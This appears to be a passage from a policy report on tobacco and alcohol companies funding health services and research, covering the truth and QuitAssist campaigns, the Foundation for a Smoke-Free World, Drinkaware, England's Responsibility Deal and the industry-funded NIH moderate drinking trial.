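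Two larger studies measured exposure by how often advertisements had aired in each television market, rather than relying on memory. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) combined these figures for the truth campaign with national school surveys of about 50,000 students a year. They found that smoking fell from 25.3% to 18.0% of students between 1999 and 2002, and attributed about 22% of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. Wakefield and colleagues (2006) used the same method to study tobacco companies' anti-smoking advertisements, with 103,172 students in 75 markets, and controlled for other anti-smoking advertising. Company advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to their beliefs or behavior. Among students in the 10th and 12th grades, each additional viewing of the advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking was associated with 12% higher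 odds of having smoked in the past month.

The funding effect is a concern for research on truth as well as for research funded by tobacco companies. Staff of the foundation that ran truth were among the researchers in both Farrelly studies and in Davis and colleagues' study, so they were assessing their own organisation's work. Wakefield's study involved no one from the foundation and gives more independent support for the finding that company campaigns did not work. The evidence for truth's benefits comes largely from people with a stake in the result. That includes the highest estimate, also by Farrelly and reported in *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, that the campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004.

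The companies' campaigns may have failed because their sponsors would not let them criticise the industry. McDaniel and colleagues cite research that advertisements containing such criticism are highly effective at reducing youth smoking. Philip Morris's dealings with the Caron Foundation, a Pennsylvania addiction treatment centre, suggest how a sponsor could limit criticism. In 2001 the company agreed to give Caron nearly $284,000 to run the American Lung Association's quitting course in schools, but the association refused to let a Philip Morris partner use it. In the talks that followed, Levy apparently raised concerns about how such courses portrayed the industry. Caron then compared the alternatives, assured the company that one of them "in no way bashes the tobacco industry", and offered to remove the few critical parts of another.

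Levy replied that the company did not want to change any course and cared only about finding one that worked. But the programme that Philip Morris then funded in 53 schools contained no criticism of the industry, and Caron's own later course appears to contain none either. Even before the first grant, the company had asked a Caron vice president to speak to state legislators in favour of the industry's preferred kind of prevention teaching. Charities in federal comment records similarly became more active on their donors' issues soon after a grant, but in Caron's case the company's request is documented.

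Kessler found in 2006 that the companies' youth programmes were not designed to prevent youth smoking effectively, as the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts. The ruling and the memos are strong evidence that the companies intended the programmes as a substitute for regulation, but weaker evidence that this worked. The youth department had only just begun its work when the federal bill died in the Senate in June 1998, mainly because of a lobbying and advertising campaign against it.

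### QuitAssist

Philip Morris's service for adults grew out of a team the company formed in 2002 to consider whether it should help adult smokers quit. The team reviewed existing methods and ran 24 focus groups with smokers and former smokers. Most participants assumed someone was forcing the company to help, though nearly all thought it should offer something. McDaniel and colleagues conclude from the team's papers that the project did not start out as an empty public relations gesture.

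At the outset, the team decided that its role was "not to convince adult smokers that they should quit" and that it would help only those who had already decided to. It still considered ambitious plans, including one that combined a website with telephone counselling, research and letters to smokers listed in a company database of 20 million people. That plan would have cost $54.8 million in its first year. Consultants advised that a $25 coupon for approved quitting aids could do the most to raise quit rates. The coupon would have added $11 million a year.

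The company dropped the counselling, letters and coupons, and in September 2004 it launched a website with a printable guide. The site mostly sent people to services that others ran. The company spent $17 million on QuitAssist in 2003 and 2004, compared with $8.3 billion on marketing its products in 2003 alone. Once the site was running, it spent most of the money on publicizing it. In 2005 the company planned to spend $24.4 million on advertising its support for quitting, more than twice what the coupons would have cost.

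Independent studies of QuitAssist had discouraging results. Its visitors were more likely than visitors to other quitting websites to report that the site had not helped or had made things worse. This comparison is weak because different sites may attract different smokers. In another study, smokers who watched a QuitAssist advertisement were more likely to smoke afterwards than those who watched a truth advertisement or one unrelated to smoking. The researchers attributed this to the advertisement's repeated images and mentions of cigarettes.

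Philip Morris also paid for research on quitting smoking. In 2004 it gave Duke University $15 million to found a centre for this research, and by 2012 its support had passed $37 million. The contract required Duke to acknowledge the money but did not set research topics, which left the scientists more freedom than special projects had. Duke researchers also planned two evaluations of QuitAssist, but neither produced published results. The lead investigator of one evaluation confirmed that its results were not published.

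In its racketeering case, the government asked for an industry-funded programme to help smokers quit, at $130 billion over 25 years, then cut the request to $10 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Judge Kessler did not order the programme, because an earlier appeals court decision had limited the remedies to preventing future violations. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar".

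### The 1998 settlement

In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, forty-six states gave up their claims for the cost of treating smokers, and the four biggest cigarette makers agreed to pay them $206 billion over 25 years, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes. The companies could not choose how the states spent the money or stop paying if they disliked the results. They also accepted limits on marketing, including a ban on cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising, so the agreement combined payment with something close to upstream rules.

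The 1998 settlement also required the industry's Council for Tobacco Research, Tobacco Institute and Center for Indoor Air Research to dissolve, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. Two years later Philip Morris started an external research programme structured like the center, and three of its six advisory board members had earlier ties to the center. Kessler's 2006 ruling barred American tobacco companies from re-creating the dissolved bodies in form or function.

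The same companies that had paid for the old bodies funded the new American Legacy Foundation, but they had no seats on its board. The two youth campaigns are a useful comparison because cigarette makers ultimately paid for both, and only the campaign they did not control attacked them.

The companies still won some protection in the negotiations. The agreement barred the foundation from using its public education fund for "vilification" of any company. Lorillard, a cigarette maker, accused the truth campaign of vilification, and the dispute lasted until the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. Another clause required payments to the education fund after 2003 only if the participating companies held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Their share fell short, so the payments stopped. A payer that helps draft a binding agreement can thus restrict what a service says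 and how long it lasts.

States have spent little of their money on preventing smoking. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* reports that they will spend $728.6 million on prevention and help with quitting in fiscal 2026. That is 22% of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommend, and only Maine meets the recommended level. States will collect $21.7 billion from tobacco this year, of which $14.7 billion is tax and $7 billion is settlement payments, as the group's *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* shows. Campaigners usually quote prevention spending as 3.4% of the total, but it is about 10% of the settlement payments alone.

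Over the longer run the share is smaller. The yearly figures in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* add up to about $15.7 billion from 1999 to 2024, while the companies had paid states about $250 billion by then, according to The Nation's Health. Even if all the prevention spending had come from the settlement, it would be roughly 6% of those payments. Annual prevention spending fell from $749.7 million in 2002 to $456.7 million in 2012, and this year's is still below the 2002 level, even without adjusting for inflation.

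Taking control away from companies did not protect support services, because the money passed to legislators who had other uses for it. Kentucky received $94.4 million from the settlement and reserved none of it for prevention or help with quitting, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*. Florida, which had settled separately in 1997, gave its original truth programme a budget of $78 million. By 2003 legislators had cut it to $1 million, although the programme had reduced youth smoking, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign in Florida*.

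The settlement still affected smokers through prices. Cigarette makers raised prices by 45 cents a pack the same month, and higher prices reduce smoking, so the payments acted partly like a tax. The payments also rise and fall with cigarette sales, which gave state governments a financial reason to want sales to hold up. The settlement left out parts of the failed federal bill, including Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, which Congress did not grant until 2009. The settlement may have eased the pressure for a new bill, though opponents had defeated the first one before the settlement was reached.

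### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro and other brands outside the United States, promised $80 million a year for 12 years to a new foundation, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation said it would fund research to end smoking and to help tobacco farmers as demand fell. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped lead the World Health Organization's work on its tobacco treaty.

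The foundation described itself as independent and said that, under their agreement, the company could not influence how the foundation spent the money. But *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* argues from the governing documents that the company's funding depended on the foundation working towards its stated goals, which matched the company's plans to sell alternatives to cigarettes. The president appointed the board members, who received $50,000 a year each. If this reading is right, the company had no need to interfere with individual grants, because it had agreed on the foundation's purpose in advance.

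Supporters of the foundation's approach appeal to harm reduction, the idea that smokers who cannot or will not quit should have access to less dangerous sources of nicotine. They argue that a company moving away from cigarettes can share an interest with public health, and that its money can pay for work that governments neglect. Opponents doubt that the company was moving away from cigarettes. *Heated tobacco products* describes the foundation as part of a plan to restore the company's reputation and expand the market for devices that heat tobacco without burning it. The disagreement depends largely on whether such products replace cigarettes or keep people using nicotine who would otherwise have stopped. The foundation's funding made it difficult for it to persuade anyone of the answer.

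Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, compared the foundation's activities from 2017 to 2021 with a list of ways corporations have influenced science. They found marked similarities, including the production of research friendly to the industry. Starting from such a list makes resemblances easy to find, and some of the listed activities, such as funding sympathetic researchers, are common among campaigning foundations. A more concrete problem came to light in 2021, when a medical journal issued a *Correction* (2021) to an article on smoking and COVID-19. The article's author had declared no tobacco industry funding but was a paid director of a research company that had received grants from the foundation. An intermediary can make it easier for a recipient to believe, or to claim, that the money has no connection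 with the industry.

In January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. When Yach later invited the World Health Organization's executive board to cooperate with the foundation, 120 organisations and 182 individuals urged the board to decline. The WHO's director-general declined in early 2019 and recommended that governments do the same, according to *Public health round-up*.

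In 2023, about halfway through the 12-year pledge, the foundation accepted a final $122.5 million from the company and ended the agreement. In 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more money from the industry. The organisation has more freedom now that the company can no longer threaten to withhold next year's payment. But it still spends money that came from a cigarette maker, so those who objected to the source have little reason to change their minds.

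### Article 5.3

The refusals had a legal background. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which came into force in 2005, has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet companies only when necessary, to keep those meetings open to public scrutiny, and to refuse partnerships with the industry. They also advise governments against endorsing or joining what companies call social responsibility programmes. This advice addresses one route to substitution, in which a funded service gives a company a reason to meet the people who might regulate it.

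*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the foundation an attempt to get round Article 5.3 and presents its isolation as evidence that the rule works. It also says the foundation was rejected entirely because of who funded it, not because of the positions it argued for. Defenders of harm reduction could fairly object that this may have kept a good idea from being heard. The argument for accepting that risk is that judging each proposal on its merits requires evidence, which tobacco companies had spent decades distorting.

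The treaty does not explain every refusal. Most of the 17 deans worked in the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it, and they were following their schools' existing policies against tobacco money. American government bodies had no such rule. When the Food and Drug Administration commissioned the Institute of Medicine to report on products that might reduce the harm of smoking, the institute's committee wanted to hear from every interested party, so it invited cigarette makers to contribute. The companies used lawyers and consultants to prepare their messages and were satisfied with the report, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

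Article 5.3 restricts what governments do, so it does not stop a cigarette maker from paying for a university centre or a quitting website. It also applies only to tobacco, and no treaty requires governments to protect their policies from the influence of brewers or bookmakers in the same way.

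## Alcohol: Drinkaware and England's Responsibility Deal

Researchers who study the drinks industry have no equivalent of the tobacco archive. They mostly work from public documents, as Lyness and McCambridge (2014) note in *The alcohol industry, charities and policy influence in the UK*. The British record therefore shows what companies paid for and what ministers did more clearly than what the companies intended. Drinks companies fund Drinkaware, a charity that informs people about alcohol. From 2011 to 2015 they also took part in the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a set of voluntary pledges agreed with the government in England. During those years Scotland passed a law setting a minimum price for alcohol, while the government in London promised a minimum price for England and then dropped the plan.

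### How Drinkaware began and what it may say

Drinks companies founded the Portman Group in 1989 to handle public concern about alcohol. The group launched the Drinkaware website in 2004, the same year a government strategy gave it responsibility for informing the public. In 2006 the group signed a memorandum with the Department of Health, the Home Office and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which turned the website into a charity.

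Drinkaware had an income of £5.1 million when Lyness and McCambridge examined its accounts, and 98% of it came from the alcohol industry. The industry's share was still above 90% several years later, according to Walls, Hawkins and Durrance-Bagale (2021) in *Local Government Stakeholder Perceptions of Legitimacy and Conflict of Interest*. The donations are voluntary, although companies in the Responsibility Deal pledged to keep them at the level set out in memoranda with the government.

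At first the industry and the public health community had equal numbers on Drinkaware's board, and the charity shared a building with the Portman Group. In 2012 a committee of MPs concluded that the charity's "perceived lack of independence needs to be tackled". A review published the next year found no evidence of undue industry influence. *Be aware of Drinkaware* (McCambridge, Kypri and colleagues, 2013) objects that the agency that conducted the review had a history of working for the alcohol industry, and that a Heineken director sat on the panel overseeing it. After the review, Drinkaware moved to separate premises and removed industry representatives from its board, though donors could still withhold their money.

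Drinkaware offers individual drinkers a unit calculator, an app for tracking consumption and tips for cutting down, and it produces lessons for children aged nine to 14. It does not campaign for higher prices or limits on marketing. The charity told MPs in 2012 that its founding memorandum barred it from lobbying or talking about policy. Even if Drinkaware kept strictly to that rule, the rule would suit its donors, because it would stop the country's main source of public information on alcohol from recommending the laws most likely to reduce drinking.

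McCambridge and colleagues argue that Drinkaware did not keep to it. In evidence to an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the charity had argued that education could change Britain's drinking culture, given enough investment for long enough. On its web page about minimum pricing, it warned that happy hours would become "slightly less cheerful" and mentioned no evidence in favour of the policy. The page dated from Gordon Brown's time as prime minister, so the charity may have left it up during the 2012 debate through neglect rather than as part of a campaign. *Be aware of Drinkaware* is a debate article that relies on selected examples and does not count how often such material appeared.

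### Alcohol and cancer

In a more systematic study of what industry-funded bodies told the public about cancer, *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer*, Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018) collected text from the websites and documents of 27 organisations in late 2016. One site was inaccessible. Of the remaining 26 organisations, 21 were information bodies like Drinkaware and five were drinks producers. The researchers found significant omissions or misrepresentations at 24 of the 26.

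Thirteen of the information bodies and all five producers left out either cancer altogether or particular cancers. Five organisations denied a link with at least one type of cancer. Twelve information bodies said that only heavy or binge drinking carried a risk of some common cancers, although the risk of breast cancer and several others begins to rise at low levels of drinking. Eight presented alcohol as one risk among many.

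Deciding whether a passage misleads involves judgement. Two researchers coded the quotations independently, and their agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.4, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement). The difference between "no risk" and "low risk" also matters. Petticrew and colleagues accept that the added risk from light drinking is low, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, in its own summary, *Alcohol industry misleading the public about alcohol-related cancer risk* (2017), told people who drink within the guidelines not to be too concerned about cancer.

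Petticrew and colleagues used Drinkaware as an example of distraction. They quoted a passage from its breast cancer page that listed sex, age, family history and pregnancy as risk factors, and criticised the passage for not acknowledging alcohol's independent effect. Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), who were Drinkaware's research staff and medical advisers, replied in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website*. They pointed out that earlier paragraphs on the same page stated that alcohol increases the risk of breast cancer, by 7–12% for every 10 grams drunk per day. Petticrew and colleagues had reproduced those paragraphs in their study's supplementary material.

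Drinkaware's argument about that page is more convincing. Its reply did not defend the other organisations, some of which had made plainly false statements. In *The strategies of alcohol industry SAPROs* (2018), Petticrew and colleagues responded to Drinkaware and maintained that it had published other misleading information on cancer.

The cancer study had no comparison group, so it could not show that industry-funded bodies did worse than other health charities. A later study of Twitter posts did have a comparison and, according to *Alcohol Policy and Public Health*, found that industry-funded organisations were less likely to mention cancer risk and more likely to post about drinkers' behaviour. Drinkaware's medical panel objected to that study too. In a published comment, Sim, Chick and colleagues (2019) called it "highly misleading" to describe an alcohol education charity as part of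 the industry's social responsibility work.

### The Responsibility Deal

The Deal took shape while the Conservatives were still in opposition. In 2008 Andrew Lansley, then their lead on health, convened a commission of food, alcohol, retail and fitness companies. An executive of the consumer goods company Unilever chaired it, and Unilever also provided the premises and secretariat, according to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (Hawkins and McCambridge, 2019). When Lansley launched the Deal as health secretary in March 2011, he presented it as a voluntary alternative to law, promising "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

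The alcohol network had one chair from public health and one from the industry. The first industry chair ran the Wine and Spirit Trade Association, and his successor ran the Portman Group. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) report in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* that by September 2013, people from large alcohol companies and trade associations held 11 of the network's 15 seats. The imbalance was probably smaller at the start, because most of the remaining health groups had resigned that summer. But health campaigners told Hawkins and McCambridge that government and industry had settled the framework of the pledges before inviting them.

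Companies chose which pledges to sign. They could promise to help put unit content, drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning on more than 80% of products by the end of 2013, to prevent under-age sales, or to keep alcohol posters at least 100 metres from schools. In 2012, companies announced another pledge to take a billion units of alcohol (a unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol) a year out of the market by the end of 2015.

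Six health bodies, including the British Medical Association, joined the early talks but refused to sign. In the Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal*, they jointly objected that the pledges were not specific or measurable and that ministers had not said what they would do if the pledges failed. They had proposed that companies stop advertising alcohol on price, stop advertising it in cinemas at films for under-18s, and put health warnings on every product. The final pledges contained neither advertising limit, and the only health warning they required on labels was about pregnancy.

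Other groups, including Cancer Research UK, stayed in. Some thought they had to cooperate to get a law on minimum pricing. Participants recalled that officials would not let them discuss tax or minimum pricing in the network, saying these were outside the Department of Health's remit. Groups that had refused to join found it harder to see ministers. They asked for a separate forum without the industry, but the government granted it only after the remaining health groups had also resigned.

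Hawkins and McCambridge conclude that the Deal narrowed the range of policies under discussion. They base this on 26 interviews in 2018, several years after the events, none of them with people from the industry. Their findings are good evidence of how officials and campaigners experienced the Deal, but weaker evidence of why ministers acted as they did. One campaigner thought the Deal had been useful because health groups could now answer the claim that partnership would work if they took part.

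### What the pledges changed

The Department of Health paid for an independent evaluation of the Deal. In an earlier paper from that evaluation, also titled *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues examined whether companies had promised anything new. They read the plans that signatories filed for four of the alcohol pledges and counted 432 actions. They judged that the Deal had probably brought about 49 of these (11%) and possibly another 104 (24%). Companies had already taken or started the remaining 279 (65%) when the Deal began.

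The results differed a good deal from pledge to pledge:

| Pledge | Signatories | Signatories whose plans probably or possibly owed something to the Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 92 | 37 (40%) |
| Under-age sales | 63 | 16 (25%) |
| Advertising and marketing | 92 | 18 (20%) |
| Removing units of alcohol | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Labelling offered little scope for new action because the industry had agreed to similar labels in 2007. The pledge on units did better, and its signatories included large producers and supermarkets whose decisions affect many drinkers. But companies more often reported launching or promoting weaker drinks than reducing the alcohol in existing ones, and a new weak beer reduces alcohol consumption only if people choose it instead of a stronger one.

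The evaluators had no baseline and no comparable country without the Deal, so they relied on judgement. They took companies' plans at face value, which would tend to make the Deal look more effective. Companies also gave them less information over time. In its 2012 form for the labelling pledge, the government asked companies eight numerical questions about their progress, but in the 2013 form it asked them only to describe it. About 14% of the 2014 progress reports repeated the previous year's text.

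### The billion units

In December 2014 the Department of Health announced that the pledge to cut alcohol units had beaten its target two years early, with 1.3 billion units removed between 2011 and 2013. Holmes, Angus and Meier (2015), alcohol policy researchers at the University of Sheffield, asked the department to withdraw the report. Their article, *UK alcohol industry's 'billion units pledge'*, describes problems with its method and data. One of the three sat on an advisory board of the Institute of Alcohol Studies, which campaigns for stronger alcohol policy, but readers can check most of the objections themselves.

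The department multiplied the change in each type of drink's average strength by the volume sold in 2011. This assumes that people drink the same volume when drinks get weaker. If people drank 100 litres of beer at 5% alcohol (500 units) one year and 130 litres at 4% (520 units) two years later, they would have drunk 20 more units, but the department would have counted 100 units as removed.

Nearly all of the 1.3 billion units came from beer. Holmes and colleagues attribute 870 million of them to a change in how the tax authority recorded beer, which would leave about 430 million, less than half the target. The government had also raised tax on strong beer and cut it on weak beer in 2011, so some of the remaining fall may have come from these tax changes rather than the pledge. The average strength of beer had already been falling since 2000.

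The department had also changed its method after health representatives resigned from the group monitoring the pledge. Using the new method, its first report estimated that 253 million units had been removed. The original method would have shown 359 million added. The change made little difference to the second report. This does not prove that the pledge failed, and Holmes and colleagues doubted that the available data could show whether it had. But ministers increasingly cited the pledge as proof of what voluntary deals could achieve, and a 2014 government report on reducing early deaths mentioned no other alcohol measure.

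### Minimum pricing in England and Scotland

A minimum unit price sets a floor price that rises with the amount of alcohol in a drink. At 50p a unit, a shop cannot sell a bottle of wine containing nine units for less than £4.50. This raises the price of the cheapest alcohol, whereas most of the industry's voluntary measures do not change prices.

The government promised a minimum price for alcohol in England in its alcohol strategy of 23 March 2012, and details of the billion units pledge came out the same day. The Deal was then a year old, so it had not kept minimum pricing off the government's agenda. Ministers abandoned the plan in the summer of 2013, a decision that a Conservative MP with a medical background blamed on industry lobbying. They did ban the sale of alcohol for less than the duty and VAT due on it, a much weaker limit.

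The decision led almost all the remaining health groups to leave the alcohol network. The two that stayed, Addaction and Mentor UK, had both taken money from drinks companies. Addaction, a treatment charity, received £351,000 from Heineken in 2011/12, which was 0.7% of the charity's income. Mentor UK, which runs prevention programmes for children, received a quarter of its income from the drinks company Diageo in 2008/09. Lyness and McCambridge found these links by searching the registers of British charities. They identified five charities that took industry money and were active in alcohol policy. There may be others, because charities need not disclose their donors.

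The money may have influenced the two charities' decision to stay, or they may simply have believed in working with companies. Both still supported minimum pricing, the main issue, and criticised the government for dropping it. *New responsibility deal alcohol pledges published* reports that Addaction welcomed further voluntary pledges in 2014 on super-strength drinks in large cans and weaker house wines. The government disbanded the alcohol network in 2015 with little publicity.

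Scotland's parliament passed its minimum pricing law in 2012, but industry groups challenged it in court and the price did not take effect until May 2018. *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations in Scotland* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England up to the end of 2020. It estimated that the policy had reduced deaths wholly caused by alcohol by 13.4% (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 18.4%), or about 156 deaths a year (69 to 243). The estimated fall in hospital admissions, 4.1%, was not statistically significant. The estimates assume that deaths in Scotland would otherwise have followed the English trend, and the last months of data fall in the pandemic, which changed drinking habits in both countries.

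If the minimum price had saved as many lives each year from 2012 as it did once in force, it would have prevented roughly 900 deaths during the six-year delay, with a range from about 400 to 1,450. This only indicates the scale, since the effect in those years could have been larger or smaller. Litigation caused the delay, rather than the funding of a service. Drinkaware operated in Scotland under the same memorandum, and the parliament still passed the law.

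The evidence that voluntary action replaced a rule in England is weaker. Ministers abandoned a minimum unit price in the same period as the Deal and its billion units pledge, and later cited the pledge to defend their approach. But they may have dropped the price because of direct lobbying, fear of unpopularity or the legal fight in Scotland, and then used the pledge to justify the decision. Scotland had no Deal, but it also differed from England in other ways. McCambridge and colleagues note that its government had no close relationship with the alcohol industry, which could explain why it chose legislation over partnership.

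### Drink Free Days and after

In 2018 Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, joined Drinkaware in a campaign called Drink Free Days. It encouraged people aged 40 to 64 to go without alcohol on some days each week, in line with official guidelines. Few people objected to the advice, but critics feared that the partnership would lend Drinkaware the agency's credibility and draw attention away from pricing.

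The agency commissioned a review, in which Walls and colleagues surveyed the directors of public health in English local authorities. Only 25 of 118 replied. Eleven had promoted the campaign and 13 had not. Ten thought the partnership was not legitimate and six thought it was, though ten agreed that Drinkaware had a legitimate role in public health information. With so few replies, the survey shows that local officials were divided but not how many took each side. In interviews, some officials said that after years of budget cuts they could not afford to turn down a free campaign. Another was happy for the industry to give the government money for campaigns, as long as the industry had no say in their message.

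Some charities refuse all industry money, but it has become harder to decide what counts as industry money as companies sell more alcohol-free drinks. Alcohol Change UK has a strict policy against alcohol industry funding. In 2024–25, less than 0.6% of its funds came from Lucky Saint, an alcohol-free beer brand that also owns a pub that sells ordinary alcohol. Holmes, Field and Drummond disclose in *Examining definitions and cues associated with alcohol‐free and low‐alcohol drinks* that the brand joined the Portman Group as an associate in March 2025.

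Drinkaware's five-year strategy, published in June 2026, aims to cut the number of risky drinkers in the UK by two million by 2030 through behaviour campaigns, partnerships and digital tools (Lloyd, 2026, *Drinkaware launches five-year plan, targets 2m cut in 'risky drinkers'*). A target for drinking is more demanding than a count of website visits. But if the number of risky drinkers falls, Drinkaware will have to separate its own effect from those of taxes, prices and changing habits, which the Department of Health failed to do with the billion units.

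Price rules have continued to diverge within Britain. Wales, which also has a minimum price, has raised it to 65p a unit, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *October 2026* (2026) bulletin. The bulletin also reports that alcohol duty will rise with inflation and that deaths caused specifically by alcohol fell by 3% in Scotland, though one year's figure cannot show what the minimum price contributed. England still has no minimum price. The institute's *November 2026* (2026) bulletin reports that MPs, doctors and charities called for one that month, 13 years after ministers abandoned the plan.

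## Alcohol: the US drinking trial paid for by brewers and distillers

Drinks companies have released few internal papers, but a US trial of moderate drinking left a large set of emails. In February 2018 researchers began recruiting for the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, to test whether one drink a day protects the heart. The trial was a project of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Five brewers and distillers had agreed to pay for most of it through a foundation that raises private money for NIH. NIH ended the trial that June and published emails in which officials, scientists and company executives discussed the plans.

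The trial addressed a real scientific dispute. Since 1974, many studies have found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers, as Oppenheimer and Bayer (2019) recount in *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* Critics reply that the non-drinkers include people who gave up alcohol because they were ill, which makes drinkers look healthy by comparison. A 2006 analysis identified seven studies without this error, which showed no significant difference in death rates between drinkers and long-term abstainers. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning people at random to drink or abstain.

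### The planned design

Spiegelman, Lovato and colleagues (2020) describe the trial's design in *The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)*. The investigators planned to enrol 7,800 people aged 50 or over who were at high risk of cardiovascular disease. One group would have one standard drink (11–15 grams of alcohol) every day, and the other would abstain. Follow-up would average six years.

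The main outcome was the time until a participant died of any cause or first had one of four events: a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke caused by a blocked artery, a hospital stay for angina, or a procedure to restore blood flow in the arteries of the heart or neck. Diabetes was a secondary outcome. The researchers planned to monitor cancer, heart failure, injuries and alcohol use disorders as possible adverse effects. They calculated that the trial had a better than 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in the main outcome.

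Press reports usually put the trial's cost at $100 million over ten years, with about two-thirds coming from the industry. *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2018) gives NIH's own figures of $67.7 million in private donations and $20 million from its National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, which put the private share at 77%. *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (Healio, 2018) lists Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard among the donors.

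### How it could find a benefit and miss a harm

Critics thought the trial was too small to detect added cancers, and an invented example shows why. Suppose each group has 3,900 people, and 15% of the abstainers (585) have one of the main outcomes. If a daily drink cuts that risk by 15%, about 497 drinkers will have one, 88 fewer. Chance would produce a gap of more than about 62 only one time in 20, so the trial would probably detect the benefit.

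Suppose half of each group are women, and 39 of the abstaining women (2%) develop breast cancer within six years. If a daily drink raises the risk by 10%, in line with the figures on Drinkaware's website, the drinkers will have about four extra cases. Chance often produces a gap that large, and the gap would have to be about 17 cases to be statistically significant. The researchers could therefore count every cancer correctly and still report no significant increase.

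The length of the trial made this more likely, because cancers grow slowly and many would appear only after follow-up ended. The choice of outcomes had a similar effect. The main outcome did not include heart failure, so a treatment that prevented heart attacks but caused heart failure could look better than it was. Rabin reports in *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking* that Barry Kramer of the National Cancer Institute, who reviewed the plan for NIH, wrote that it was "set to show the benefit while missing the harm".

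Each of these choices is defensible. Recruiting people at high risk of heart disease produces more events, so the trial can be smaller and cheaper. Excluding people at high risk of breast cancer protects volunteers. Few trials are large enough to measure every side effect, and this one did at least count deaths from any cause. But together the choices left the trial with little chance of detecting a rise in cancer, and a company could still have announced that it found fewer heart attacks and no significant rise in cancer.

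The scientists knew about this limit. In 2016 they told grant reviewers that the trial was "not powered to identify negative health effects", according to Rabin. A trial with that limit couldn't show that drinking was safe. Yet in February 2015 the lead investigator, Kenneth Mukamal, and officials at the alcohol institute had edited an email to an industry group to say that one important finding "will be showing that moderate drinking is safe".

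### Contacts before the competition for funds

In March 2018, the New York Times reported on the trial's links to the industry. NIH's director, Francis Collins, then asked a working group of his advisory committee to review the trial. The group relied mainly on emails from June 2013 to February 2015, before the institute invited applications for the money.

In June 2013 the institute's staff wrote what they called a "business" proposal. They argued that only a randomised trial could settle the question, and suggested industry funding because the institute probably could not afford one. Under the proposal, the institute alone would control the design, the choice of lead investigator and the analysis. But Oppenheimer and Bayer also quote the line "all attribution of funding would be to NIH grants", which would have left the companies unnamed.

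*Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) uses the emails to trace what the companies did. Two researchers approached Diageo in 2013, and Diageo brought in trade associations. The International Center for Alcohol Policies, an industry body, later gathered questions from other producers. The companies raised 14 issues, including whether breast cancer would be an outcome, how many people would take part and how the researchers would communicate negative results. *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (Begley and Joseph, 2018) reports that scientists told executives in 2014 that the trial was a "unique opportunity" to show that moderate drinking is safe and lowers the risk of common diseases.

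During a call that December, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish unfavourable results. Mukamal said they would and added that they were "not enrolling people of high risk for breast cancer". Carlsberg suggested trial centres in Russia, China and Denmark. The trial later had a site in Copenhagen but none in Russia or China, and the researchers may have had their own reasons for choosing Copenhagen. The emails show that companies discussed the design in detail, but are weaker evidence that any particular request changed it.

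The trial may have been biased even if the companies changed nothing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that asking for the money was itself a source of bias, because officials and researchers had to convince the companies that the trial served their interests. Borkowski (2018) had raised this possibility before NIH released the emails. Her main concern was that researchers who knew they needed sponsors might have designed the trial to attract them. For instance, earlier trials had usually supplied one type of alcohol, while this one let participants choose beer, wine or spirits. Both brewers and distillers would therefore have benefited from a favorable result, though Mukamal and his colleagues had also argued in print for letting participants choose.

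In its formal response to the review, NIH (2018) said that two or three of the scientists who later led the trial had contributed to the structure and content of the call for applications while staff were writing it. The institute did not present the call at an open meeting of its advisory council. The working group concluded that the scientists' contacts with staff gave Mukamal an advantage over other applicants and in effect steered the money to him. When peer reviewers warned that industry involvement could bias the findings, a senior official advised his team to ignore them, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*.

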